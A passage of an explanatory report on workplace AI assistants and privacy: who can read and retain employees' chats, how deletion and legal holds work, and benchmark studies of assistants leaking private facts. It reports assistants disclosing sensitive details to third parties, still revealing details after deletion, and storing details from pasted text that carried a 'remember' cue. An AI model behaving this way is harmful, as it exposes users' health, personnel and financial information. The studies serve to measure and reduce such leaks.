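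Interviews help explain why the predictions are weak. In *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians*, Tawfik, Sebok-Syer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 physicians and four clinic managers about the measures used in an earlier model. Several physicians liked to talk through their reasoning with patients while writing notes, which increased their logged time, but they found the work more fulfilling. The earlier model had predicted burnout poorly for individuals but looked more promising for identifying clinics at risk, where such differences between people may average out.

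### Where predictions break down

A pattern that a model learns from one group of workers can also be wrong for another. *Predicting physician departure with machine learning on EHR use patterns* (Lopez, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict which of 319 physicians would leave within six months. More time in the records software went with a lower risk of leaving among physicians who had been there for less than ten years, but with a higher risk among most of those who had been there longer. The model could take length of service into account, but a simpler rule drawn from newer physicians would have misjudged the longer-serving ones.

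Data from devices has similar problems. Nepal, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace*, reviewed studies that used fitness trackers, phones and location beacons. One study used trackers and phones to separate higher from lower performers among 554 office workers, with an AUROC of 0.83. Another classified nurses as above or below the median for anxiety with about 58% accuracy, when guessing would have been right about half the time. They warn that a method that works on one population or outcome may not work on another.

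Models fitted to one person may do better than general ones. The survey describes a study of 14 office workers in which personal models of stress, focus and wakefulness beat a general model by 3% to 52%, depending on the measure. This matters for work assistants because they can build up a long record of one user.

Studies disagree on whether mouse movements reveal stress. Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, put 994 people through mouse tasks under high or low stress and found no clear link between stress and how they moved the mouse. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* reports a seven-week study of ordinary office work that did find a link. The paper acknowledges that harder tasks might affect both stress and mouse movements.

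Calendars are also a poor guide to what people want. Sun, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *Rhythm of Work*, analysed 6.9 million meetings of 211,000 workers at a multinational company and compared the calendars of 101 of them with their survey answers. People generally preferred to avoid meetings at the edges of the day or week, but their calendars rarely reflected this except in some cases, such as when they had organised the meeting themselves. An assistant that inferred a preference for early Monday meetings from a calendar full of them would often be wrong.

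### What a flag is worth

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 workers are burnt out, and a detector flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 80 people who are burnt out and 180 who are not, so only 31% of the people it flags are burnt out. It also misses 20 workers who are.

A vendor could truthfully call this detector 80% accurate, since it classifies 800 of the 1,000 workers correctly. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly. The share of correct flags is low mainly because burnout is rare in this company. If half the workers were burnt out, 80% of the flags would be correct.

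Real detectors can be much worse. Tawfik and colleagues' model caught 62% of the burnt-out physicians and correctly cleared 64% of the others. At the same rates, it would flag 386 of the 1,000 workers, and only 62 of those flagged (16%) would be burnt out. The model for predicting departures had a better AUROC of 0.82, but when Lopez and colleagues tested it, only 30 of its 427 flags (7%) were followed by a departure within six months. Its reported accuracy of 97% was slightly lower than it would have been if the model had predicted that nobody would leave.

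Whether 31% is good enough depends on how the result is used. If the assistant privately suggests a day off, 180 people get a suggestion they can ignore. If a manager sees the list, those 180 may lose a demanding project or a promotion because of a condition they don't have. Nepal and colleagues make a similar point about hiring and firing in their 2022 survey, where a model's good average performance doesn't help a person it misjudges.

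Wrong guesses also upset people when nobody else is involved. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that generated inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of the inferences. Participants found 22 of these both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool had mistaken a detail in a job advert that one person pasted in for a fact about that person, and another person's one-off request for a habit. A work mailbox contains many messages that could mislead an assistant in the same way, such as forwarded CVs, other people's sick notes and questions asked on a colleague's behalf.

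A wrong inference can be harder to correct than a wrong record. A worker can ask HR to fix her date of birth, but she can't dispute an inference that she is pregnant if she doesn't know the assistant has made it. Disproving it might also require her to reveal something else, such as the real reason for her appointments.

### A guess that nobody sees

One view is that an assistant does not expose a worker by drawing a conclusion about her that it never displays. Under contextual integrity, a privacy breach requires information to flow to somebody, and no colleague or manager has learned anything. A model that briefly takes a worker's tiredness into account, gives better advice and keeps no record of it has arguably helped her. Preventing all such guesses would also make advice worse, because the assistant has to infer why somebody is struggling.

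Participants in the ChatGPT study gave this view some support. They rated their comfort with the inferences at about 4 out of 5 on average, and reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using the inferences to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with use by advertisers (2.58) or by outside apps that act on a user's behalf (2.34). Some accepted accurate inferences as long as they could limit who else used them.

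The opposing view is that exposure begins once the system draws the conclusion, because the worker has lost control over it. The assistant may store the conclusion, use it in later advice or make it available to whoever inspects the account. In the same study, 17 of the 18 participants identified at least one inference that was accurate but went too far. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another saw an inference about her struggles with caregiving and coursework and was startled to realise that "I've shared this much with... OpenAI".

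These reactions can't settle the question. The participants volunteered to put their chat histories through the tool, so they may have been less worried than most people, and the study didn't cover accounts that an employer can inspect. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT itself may never have drawn them. Showing people the inferences also changed what was being studied.

The first view is convincing when the guess is discarded after one private answer. It is weaker when the assistant also writes to other people, as the assistants in *InferPriv* did. Three of them almost never named the sensitive attribute, but it still affected what they asked for, and the recipient could often infer it. A user who checked the draft only for the name of her illness would usually have missed the disclosure.

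## Who can read what a worker tells the assistant, and how long is it kept?

When Karin asks Copilot why she never finishes her work, her question and the reply become company records. Employers may need such records to answer a regulator, investigate a complaint or hand over evidence in a lawsuit, so vendors give them tools for searching what staff have typed. Being Karin's manager doesn't give Dana access to her chats, but a compliance officer, an administrator or a company lawyer may be able to read them.

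### The routes into an employer account

Microsoft keeps its tools for this in Purview, a suite for security and compliance. Five of them reach Copilot chats.

| Route | What it shows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | When Karin used Copilot, in which app, and which stored files it opened | Administrators with audit permissions |
| Activity explorer | The same events, and the text of prompts and replies | For the text, members of a special "content viewer" group |
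| Compliance search (eDiscovery) | The full text, which the searcher can export | Staff who run legal or internal investigations |
| Message monitoring | The full text of any prompt or reply that matches a policy | Holders of certain compliance roles whom the policy also names as reviewers |
| Insider risk management | Signs of risky AI use, such as opening protected material | Risk analysts |

The audit log reveals the least. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the log does not contain the text of prompts and responses, although Microsoft says that it captures them. To read the text, an investigator can search Karin's mailbox, where Copilot saves a copy of every prompt and response in a hidden folder.

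Karin's Copilot chats are stored in the same mailbox as her email, so they also turn up in broad searches unless the investigator filters them out. Suppose a customer sues over a late payout, and the company's lawyers search the claims team's mailboxes for his name. Karin once asked Copilot to help her explain the delay, so the search finds her message. The lawyers can choose to include full conversations, which adds anything else in that conversation from the 12 hours before and after her message. If Karin had mentioned that her treatment leaves her exhausted on Fridays, the lawyers would have that too, although nobody was investigating her.

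An employer can monitor messages without a lawsuit. It writes a policy in Microsoft Purview that looks for keywords, types of sensitive information or categories such as harassment, and reviewers can see every match. Microsoft suggests that companies new to AI might want to review all interactions at first, by including every AI app, setting no conditions and setting the review percentage to 100. The drawback it mentions is that a large company might run out of storage.

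Purview replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, which should discourage casual snooping. But the reviewer still sees the whole message, and anyone who knows the claims team would recognize Karin from a message that mentions Dana, a Thursday clinic and a four-day week.

Google's equivalent is Vault, which administrators and legal personnel can use to search conversations in the Gemini app and export the results, according to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*. Google says employers can restrict what each Vault user may search and can also give outsiders access, so an outside law firm could search Karin's chats directly. Vault does not cover Google Calendar, so an investigator could not use it to export her Thursday appointment from the calendar, but could find the appointment in a chat if Gemini had repeated it there.

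According to OpenAI, its Compliance Platform supplies logs and metadata from an Enterprise customer's ChatGPT workspace to the customer's own search and security tools. When OpenAI launched the platform's API, it listed conversations, uploaded files and memories among the records that workspace owners could obtain. Anthropic has offered Claude Enterprise customers a similar Compliance API since August 2025, with access to usage data and content.

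OpenAI has become more explicit about who can read chats. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation quotes older wording under which users could view their own conversations and administrators could obtain an audit log of them. System administrators told the foundation that managers could not read other people's chats unless a user shared them. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI revised its enterprise privacy terms on 28 May 2026 to state that workspace administrators can view, export and delete users' conversations and decide how long to keep them. ConductAtlas treats this as an expansion of their authority, but it may partly be a clearer description of access they already had through the compliance interface.

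The vendors' own staff have narrower access, so what most workers tell the assistant is more likely to be read by someone at their own company. Mozilla quotes OpenAI as limiting its employees' access to resolving incidents, recovering conversations with the user's permission and meeting legal requirements. Microsoft said in 2024 that its monitoring for abuse gave it no standing access to customers' data.

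### What the worker is told

OpenAI is the most direct with workers. Its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* says that an administrator may access, export, audit, retain or delete their data, including prompts, uploaded files and replies. The administrator, not the worker, also decides whether to share the data with OpenAI to improve its models.

At companies that use Vault, Google displays a notice in the Gemini app that a user's activity "might still be visible to your Google Workspace domain admins or Vault users", according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*.

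Microsoft tells workers less than it tells compliance staff about what remains after Copilot history is deleted. In its deletion instructions, Microsoft explains that the history will clear and that Copilot will start over with no record of earlier activity, but it does not mention the copy in the hidden folder. In its guidance for compliance staff, Microsoft marks as important that the messages visible in an AI app are "not an accurate reflection" of what the company has kept. A worker who read only the deletion instructions could reasonably believe that her chats were gone.

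These notices describe what an employer could do, but neither Google nor Microsoft describes an alert that would tell Karin when somebody searches her chats. Google logs every Vault user's actions in a record that those users cannot erase. This might deter misuse, but the employer controls who sees the log. Employers may still have a legal duty to tell staff about monitoring, whatever the software displays.

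### What happens when Karin deletes a chat

A retention policy sets how long the employer keeps prompts and replies. Microsoft lets employers keep them for a set period and then delete them, keep them forever, or delete them after a set period without requiring that they be kept until then.

In Microsoft's example of the first kind, the company keeps messages for 30 days, and a worker deletes a Copilot prompt ten days after sending it. The prompt disappears from her view, but Microsoft moves it to a second hidden folder, where compliance staff can still find it. Once the 30 days are over, a routine job deletes it permanently, usually within about a week.

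Even a policy of deleting messages after one day takes longer than it sounds. The job that picks up expired messages may take seven days to run. The message must then spend at least one day in the second folder, and the next run may take another seven. The total is

$$1 + 7 + 1 + 7 = 16 \text{ days}$$

and compliance staff can search the message throughout. This isn't sinister, since Microsoft has to prevent accidental deletion of records that the company must keep. But a short retention period does not give a worker the privacy of a conversation that leaves no record.

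Microsoft (2026) told administrators in June that retention policies had not consistently covered all Copilot apps. It extended them to every supported app between 17 and 22 June.

Retention policies and legal holds did not apply to Copilot's memories when davidrobbins described them in May 2026. A memory stays until the user or an administrator deletes it, even if the chat it came from has been deleted, and compliance staff can find it until then. If Copilot has saved a memory that Karin is arranging reduced hours, she can delete it, and no policy will preserve a copy. But she has to know it exists, and the conversation behind it may still be in the hidden folder.

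Google's rules for chats are similar. Once an employer sets a Vault retention rule for the Gemini app, the rule overrides users' deletions. The retention period can be anywhere from 1 to 36,500 days (about a century) or indefinite, according to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*. The period runs from the last message in a conversation, so adding a message to an old chat restarts the period for the whole chat. After the period ends, Google takes at least another 30 days to remove the messages from all its systems.

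Temporary chats don't avoid this. If the employer uses Vault, Google logs them and keeps them under the employer's rules; otherwise, it doesn't log them. By default, companies that use Vault for Gemini don't offer workers temporary chats or deletion, which may be more honest than offering them.

The basic periods vary between products, and between accounts from the same company.

| Account | Default | What can change it |
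|---|---|---|
| Copilot, employer | Chats generally remain after the user closes them | The employer's retention policy; the worker can delete her view of them |
| Gemini app, employer | 18 months | The employer can choose 3, 18 or 36 months or turn history off; a Vault rule overrides these |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the worker deletes the chat | The employer can set a period of 90 days or more |
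| Copilot, personal | 18 months | The user can delete chats at any time |

The Gemini figures come from Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, and those for ChatGPT and personal Copilot come from OpenAI and Microsoft. Google has separate settings for Gemini's side panel in programs such as Gmail and Docs. According to *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*, an administrator can delete inactive conversations after 90, 540 or 1,080 days, keep them indefinitely, or leave the choice to the worker. The administrator can also stop workers from deleting conversations themselves.

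OpenAI recommends against short retention periods because ChatGPT would have fewer past chats to refer to. That is a disadvantage for somebody who wants advice based on several months of work. OpenAI says in its Slack app directory listing that it removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

### When the worker leaves

If Karin resigns and her company deletes her Microsoft account, she loses access to her chats, but any covered by a retention policy move to an inactive mailbox. The policy continues to apply, and compliance staff can still search them.

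When an employer deletes a worker's Google account, all its data is deleted too, including data under a retention rule or legal hold. The employer has 20 days to recover the account, but cannot recover data that Google has already purged. Google therefore advises employers not to delete accounts they may need, and sells an archive licence that keeps a former employee's data available in Vault. A company that forgets to buy one could accidentally destroy evidence. How long a worker's data is kept therefore depends more on how her employer manages accounts than on her own choices.

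A worker keeps her personal account when she leaves her job. That protects her chats from her former employer, but she may also take with her any HR correspondence, customers' details or complaints from one colleague about another that she pasted in.

### Legal holds

A legal hold stops the normal deletion schedule because records may be needed in a dispute. In Microsoft's system, a hold on a mailbox prevents permanent deletion for as long as the hold lasts. If several policies and holds cover the same chat, the longest period applies. In Google's system, a chat on hold disappears from the worker's view when she deletes it, but Vault administrators can still search and export it, as Google's *Place Gemini app messages on hold* explains.

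Google added holds and retention rules for the Gemini app on 11 June 2026. Before that, administrators could use Vault to search and export conversations but not to prevent them from being deleted. Google (2026) says that the change does not cover Gemini features inside other apps, such as "Help me write" in Gmail, because it does not retain those interactions in the same way. How long a worker's exchanges with Gemini are kept can therefore depend on whether she uses the Gemini app or a Gemini feature in another app.

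Legal holds can also cover the data of people who have no part in the dispute. In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced its journalism, and deleted chats might have contained examples.

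OpenAI said that the order affected its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or its plan for universities. Small companies tend to buy Team, since renamed Business, so OpenAI kept some workers' deleted chats because of a lawsuit about newspaper articles. The court let OpenAI stop preserving newly deleted chats from 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

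The order did not make anyone's chats public, and OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data. It matters to workers because a court can override a vendor's promise to delete data within 30 days. Workers can neither predict such a lawsuit nor do much about it.

### Chats as evidence

In the same case, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected it well enough. Removing names and addresses protects people less when a conversation describes their circumstances in detail.

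Whether chats are privileged, meaning the other side in a court case cannot demand them, depends on why somebody wrote them and with whose help. In February 2026, two American courts reached different results within days of each other.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant used Claude to prepare reports about his possible defence, then gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the reports. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to third parties, including the authorities, so Rakoff found no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The reports also fell outside the protection for lawyers' preparatory work, because Heppner had written them on his own initiative. Rakoff left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

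*Warner v. Gilbarco* is closer to Karin's position. A woman representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the company demanded records of that use. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request. He treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so using it did not disclose her preparations to an opponent or forfeit their protection.

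The rulings conflict less than they may seem to. Warner represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers, but they had not asked for the reports. Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them. They also concern preparation for a lawsuit. A worker who asks an assistant how to cope with her manager is not preparing a case, so she would probably have no such protection if a court found the chat relevant.

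Neither case involved an employer account, where the worker's position is weaker. If Karin sued the insurance company she works for after drafting her complaint in its Copilot, the company would already hold the draft. American courts have faced the same problem with employees who email their lawyers from work. A 2005 bankruptcy ruling, *In re Asia Global Crossing*, set out four questions that many of them still use: whether the company bans personal use, whether it monitors its systems, whether others have a right of access, and whether the worker knew of these policies. If a court applied these questions to a work assistant, notices such as OpenAI's and Google's would count against Karin. A vendor that honestly warns workers may also make it harder for them to claim that a chat was confidential.

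There is no well-documented public case of an employer disciplining a worker for what they confided in a workplace assistant. The closest known cases concern forbidden uses of AI. For example, KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to help him pass an internal test, which became public in February 2026. The lack of a case about confidences is only slightly reassuring, because an employer that found a damaging chat could dismiss the worker on other grounds, and such disputes often end in confidential settlements.

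### Is a personal account safer?

An employer cannot run a compliance search on a worker's personal ChatGPT or Claude account, which is a large advantage when the worker wants to discuss a manager or an illness.

A personal AI account works best on the worker's own device, because using one on a work laptop may be much less private than it looks. If the employer pays for the feature, Microsoft Purview can monitor what staff enter into outside AI services by watching browser and network activity. Microsoft's retention policies can cover the text it captures, and the supported services include the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek. On Windows computers that the company manages, other Purview rules can warn workers or block them when they paste sensitive information into an AI website.

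According to OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI may tell an employer when someone opens an account with a work email address, for example so that the employer can add the account to the company's workspace. If a worker joins a business account, its administrators may gain access to the worker's content.

With a personal account, the worker also has to rely on the vendor's memory and deletion controls. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested how well these work in the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from a home address and income to illnesses, drug use and criminal records. They chose unusual values so that an assistant could not easily guess them.

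In June and July 2026, software operated the accounts in a web browser and held about 3,800 conversations. Roughly 640 were used to feed in the details, and the rest to look for them. In some conversations, the invented users mentioned the details in passing while asking for help with an ordinary task. In others, they pasted in an email or note containing words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant would mistake somebody else's "remember" for an instruction from the user.

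Next, they deleted the chat history but left the memory in place, and compared what the assistant displayed in its memory list with what it revealed when asked about each detail. Then they deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. Some questions were direct. Others applied pressure, for instance by claiming an emergency or by setting a task that required the detail. For each set of replies they calculated a leakage rate,

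$$LR = \frac{n_l}{N}$$

where $n_l$ is the number of replies that disclosed the detail and $N$ is the number of replies. A language model did the marking and agreed with human markers on 99% of a sample of 500.

| Assistant | Share of the 83 details in its memory list | Share revealed when asked about each one | Leakage rate after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
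| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |

The first two columns cover details that users had mentioned in passing. The last averages both kinds of conversation and both kinds of question.

Jarin and colleagues describe the gap between the first two columns by saying that visible memory showed about 20% less than the assistants stored. That is a difference of 21 percentage points. In proportion, the lists showed on average only about half of what direct questions recovered. The lists in Gemini and Copilot showed nothing, while Claude's matched what it revealed. The researchers could not look inside the systems, so some of the gap may come from deleted chats that the assistants could still reach rather than from a hidden memory.

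Pasted text made the problem worse in most cases. The share of details stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from ordinary conversation, but it stored half of them when they appeared in pasted text with a cue to remember. This matters to anyone who pastes work email into a personal assistant, because colleagues often write "please remember that".

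All five assistants leaked something after deletion, but in very different amounts. On direct questions about details that had come up in passing, Claude's leakage rate fell from 10.1% with its memory in place to 0.6% after deletion. ChatGPT's fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and it still revealed details including a bowel disease, a visa approval and an estrangement from parents. Copilot's rate barely changed after ordinary conversations, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% after the pasted text, possibly because deletion worked in some accounts and failed in others.

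The test after 48 hours doesn't show that any data is kept forever, because vendors say deletion takes time, up to 30 days in OpenAI's case. But the assistants were still using the data to answer questions, which users are unlikely to expect after pressing "delete all". Gemini didn't offer the researchers the option of deleting its memories, so they could delete only its chats. Some details, such as gender, are also easy to guess, even though others had unusual values, and the paper doesn't report asking the same questions of an account that had never been given those details. Guessing could explain a rate as low as 0.6%, but not ChatGPT's.

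In a final test, Jarin and colleagues checked whether an assistant could pass stored details to other people. They used only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own during the experiments. In 31.9% of tests with its memory intact, Gemini sent the recipient a stored detail that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Across all the tests, 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and surgery after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked much less often, at about 10%. The researchers designed the prompts to draw the information out and present the result as a proof of concept, so the 31.9% figure does not estimate how often Gemini would leak stored details in ordinary emails.

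*FORGETMENOT* did not test employer or paid accounts. The Copilot in the study is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the results may not carry over. The study used only two invented people, and the exact percentages could change in a larger one. An employer could repeat the experiment on its own test accounts. Unlike the researchers, its compliance staff could search the hidden folders to check whether a deleted detail was still there.

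## Does the assistant pass on things it should keep back?

An assistant can expose Karin's private information even if nobody at her company searches her chats. When her assistant writes to Dana about the late report, it may mention Karin's treatment as the reason for the delay. A colleague's assistant might find a letter about Karin's reduced hours in a folder that the whole company can open. Someone outside the company might also hide instructions in an email to Karin, hoping her assistant will follow them and send out her data.

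Better judgement by the model would help with the message to Dana but not with the open folder, which the employer has to close. Defending against the outsider is mostly the vendor's job. Researchers have tested models' judgement on thousands of invented cases, but most of what is known about open folders and attacks comes from Microsoft and from security firms with products to sell.

### Four facts to include and four to leave out

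Fu and colleagues tested assistants' judgement with 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an invented employee asks an assistant to write to somebody, and the assistant searches the employee's email, chats, calendar and notes before sending the message. The tasks are split equally between messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, other parts of the organisation and outsiders such as suppliers.

Each task has four facts that the message needs and four that the recipient should not learn. The sensitive facts are mostly legal, personnel and financial records, but they also include office gossip and private matters such as health. The team wrote 25 of the tasks by hand and generated the other 100 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and people filtered out implausible ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simulated the mailbox and the other tools, and often buried a sensitive fact in harmless text, as a real email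 might.

Let $F(a, e)$ be 1 if the assistant's final message $a$ discloses fact $e$, and 0 if it does not. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{sens}}$ be the sensitive facts that the assistant found and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{ess}}$ the needed ones. Each message gets three scores:

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{sens}}} F(a, e)}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{sens}}|}$$

$$\text{Violation} = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{sens}}} F(a, e)$$

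$$\text{Conveyance} = \frac{\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{ess}}} F(a, e)}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{ess}}|}$$

Suppose the message to Dana should include the new delivery date, the number of open files, the name of a customer who hasn't replied and the colleague who is helping. It should leave out the treatment, Karin's request to HR, her complaint to Tom and her idea of changing teams. The assistant's draft includes three of the four needed facts and one of the four sensitive ones, the treatment. Leakage is therefore 25% and conveyance is 75%. The violation score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the draft had disclosed all four sensitive facts.

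The researchers then average the scores over all the tasks. Average leakage has to be read together with the violation rate, because it doesn't show how many messages disclosed something. If 100 messages have an average leakage of 7%, 28 of them may have disclosed one of four private facts, or seven may have disclosed everything. The violation rate would be 28% in the first case and 7% in the second.

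### What nine models disclosed

| Model | Leakage | Violations | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

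The model that disclosed sensitive information least often still did so in about one message in six, and Grok-3 did so in half of its messages. When GPT-5 disclosed something, it was usually one or two of the four facts.

In one of the worst cases, a property manager asked the assistant to negotiate a longer lease with the landlord. The assistant's email to the landlord disclosed the highest rent the company would accept, the rent at which it would walk away, and the fact that the company was about to cut staff. Some of these figures also appeared in documents the assistant needed for the task, such as the draft terms, so a filter that held back sensitive documents would also have removed the company's offer.

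Models that conveyed more of the needed facts also tended to disclose more of the facts they should have kept back. The correlation was moderate, at 0.40 with leakage and 0.39 with violations. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but its messages left out almost half of what the recipient needed. The correlation comes from 45 points, one for each model and direction. Points from the same model are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

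The trade-off between sharing needed facts and withholding sensitive ones isn't fixed. When GPT-4.1 wrote to outsiders, it conveyed 99% of the needed facts and leaked only 2.4% of the sensitive ones.

The violation rate also varied with the recipient. Averaged over the nine models, it was 40% for messages to a superior, 36% to a peer, 30% to another part of the organisation, 23% to outsiders and 21% to the sender's staff. Fu and colleagues suggest that models roughly distinguish between ranks, and between people inside and outside the company, and are more careful with some recipients than with others. There were only 25 tasks for each type of recipient, so the difference might partly reflect which secrets the tasks involving messages to superiors happened to contain. The pattern is still unwelcome for a worker like Karin, who wants above all to keep her treatment from her manager.

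Three employees checked a sample of 25 tasks. Each agreed with how the test divided facts into needed and sensitive on 82.5% to 95% of items, and they agreed with one another about as often, so some of the "violations" are matters of opinion. The figures may still be slightly too low, because GPT-5.2 also judged which facts each message disclosed, and in 38 of its 43 disagreements with the human majority, it missed a disclosure that people saw.

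### Telling the assistant to be discreet

The researchers also tried adding instructions to GPT-5's prompt, one to withhold sensitive information and another to consider the roles of sender and recipient and then whether each fact was appropriate to share.

| Instruction | Leakage | Violations | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 9.0% | 21.3% | 81.0% |
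| Consider the roles and each fact | 9.0% | 22.1% | 84.9% |

About six fewer messages in a hundred disclosed something sensitive, but GPT-5 then left out between one in seven and one in five of the needed facts, up from one in fourteen. Karin would have to check such a draft for missing facts as well as sensitive details.

Ordinary requests can also increase violations. GPT-5's violations rose substantially when the user asked for a thorough and concrete message, and the violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources or topics to include without filtering them. In one example, a manager asks for feedback on a programmer's code and tells the assistant to mention that management has discussed a formal performance plan for him. It is debatable whether the assistant or the manager commits that violation. Conveyance also fell, so asking for more detail did not produce a more complete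 message.

Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more information but also leaked more. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's leaks only slightly. Violations also rose as the researchers increased the number of facts of each type from one to twelve, and a real mailbox holds far more than twelve.

### Newer models

All nine of these models are now old. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones in a harder setting, where a whole team shares one assistant or a group of linked assistants. The project comes mainly from ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Its 265 scenarios involve decisions such as assigning work, scheduling events and discharging a patient from hospital.

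Each fact in the test has one label for whether it should affect the decision and another for which team members may know it. For example, if a colleague has a medical appointment from 10 to 11, the person scheduling a meeting needs to know that he is unavailable then, but not why.

In one arrangement, a single assistant could see everybody's data. In another, each person had their own assistant, which had to request any data it lacked from the other assistants. The researchers told every model to put privacy first.

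| Model | Unsuitable facts used, one assistant for all | Unsuitable facts used, one assistant each | Correct decisions, one for all | Correct decisions, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 73.7% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 19.7% | 78.5% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 10.4% | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
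| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 17.3% | 65.6% | 51.9% |

Separating the data reduced the use of unsuitable facts for every model in the table, but it also led to fewer correct decisions because the assistants often failed to collect the information they needed. The researchers had given every scenario a correct solution that disclosed nothing improper, so the drop in correct decisions came from the models rather than the tasks.

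These higher rates are not comparable with GPT-5's 11% leakage in the office tasks, because Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any run. They also checked the notes the assistant gathered before deciding, so a fact could count without reaching the final answer. They report that 79.6% to 100% of runs failed, but this includes runs that only missed a needed fact. With a single shared assistant, every run fails by definition, because everybody talks to a system that holds everyone's data.

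When GPT-5.6 Sol was the shared assistant, it passed on purely personal details irrelevant to the task in only 0.2% of cases. It passed on private details attached to a needed fact, such as the reason for an absence, in 35.7% of cases, and facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision in 42.9%. Karin's treatment is the reason for the late report, so it is among the kinds of facts the assistant would be most likely to pass on.

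The leaks fell substantially when the researchers marked the private details and supplied a cleaned version of each needed fact. But this requires somebody to know in advance which details are private, and the assistant is supposed to make that judgement. Filters that checked the shared assistant's output also cut the leak rate, from 24.8% to about 6%, but with the better of the two filters the assistant gathered 77.9% of the facts it needed, down from 97.0%. Giving assistants a memory helped them collect more of what they needed, but they also passed more facts to people who should not have had them.

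Assistants that operate applications by clicking and typing show similar failings. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports that 12 of 15 leading models failed more than half of its realistic scenarios. Several of the models that completed the most tasks were also among those that leaked the most. Among the strongest models, rankings by tasks completed and by discretion were almost unrelated. An employer that chooses an assistant for its test scores on office work therefore learns very little about whether it will keep information confidential.

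### When two assistants talk to each other

Assistants may increasingly deal with other assistants, for example to arrange a meeting. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 such conversations. In each, one assistant contacted another on its user's behalf, and each could see only its own user's details. The study used ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details on subjects such as health, money and housing. Its 49 situations included writing to an employer and negotiating with a landlord.

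The seven models that started the conversations were all free to download and had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Models that shared more of the details the task required also leaked more of those they should have kept back. A small reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family shared 40.5% of the needed details and leaked 4.0% of the inappropriate ones, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shared 25.7% and leaked 0.9%.

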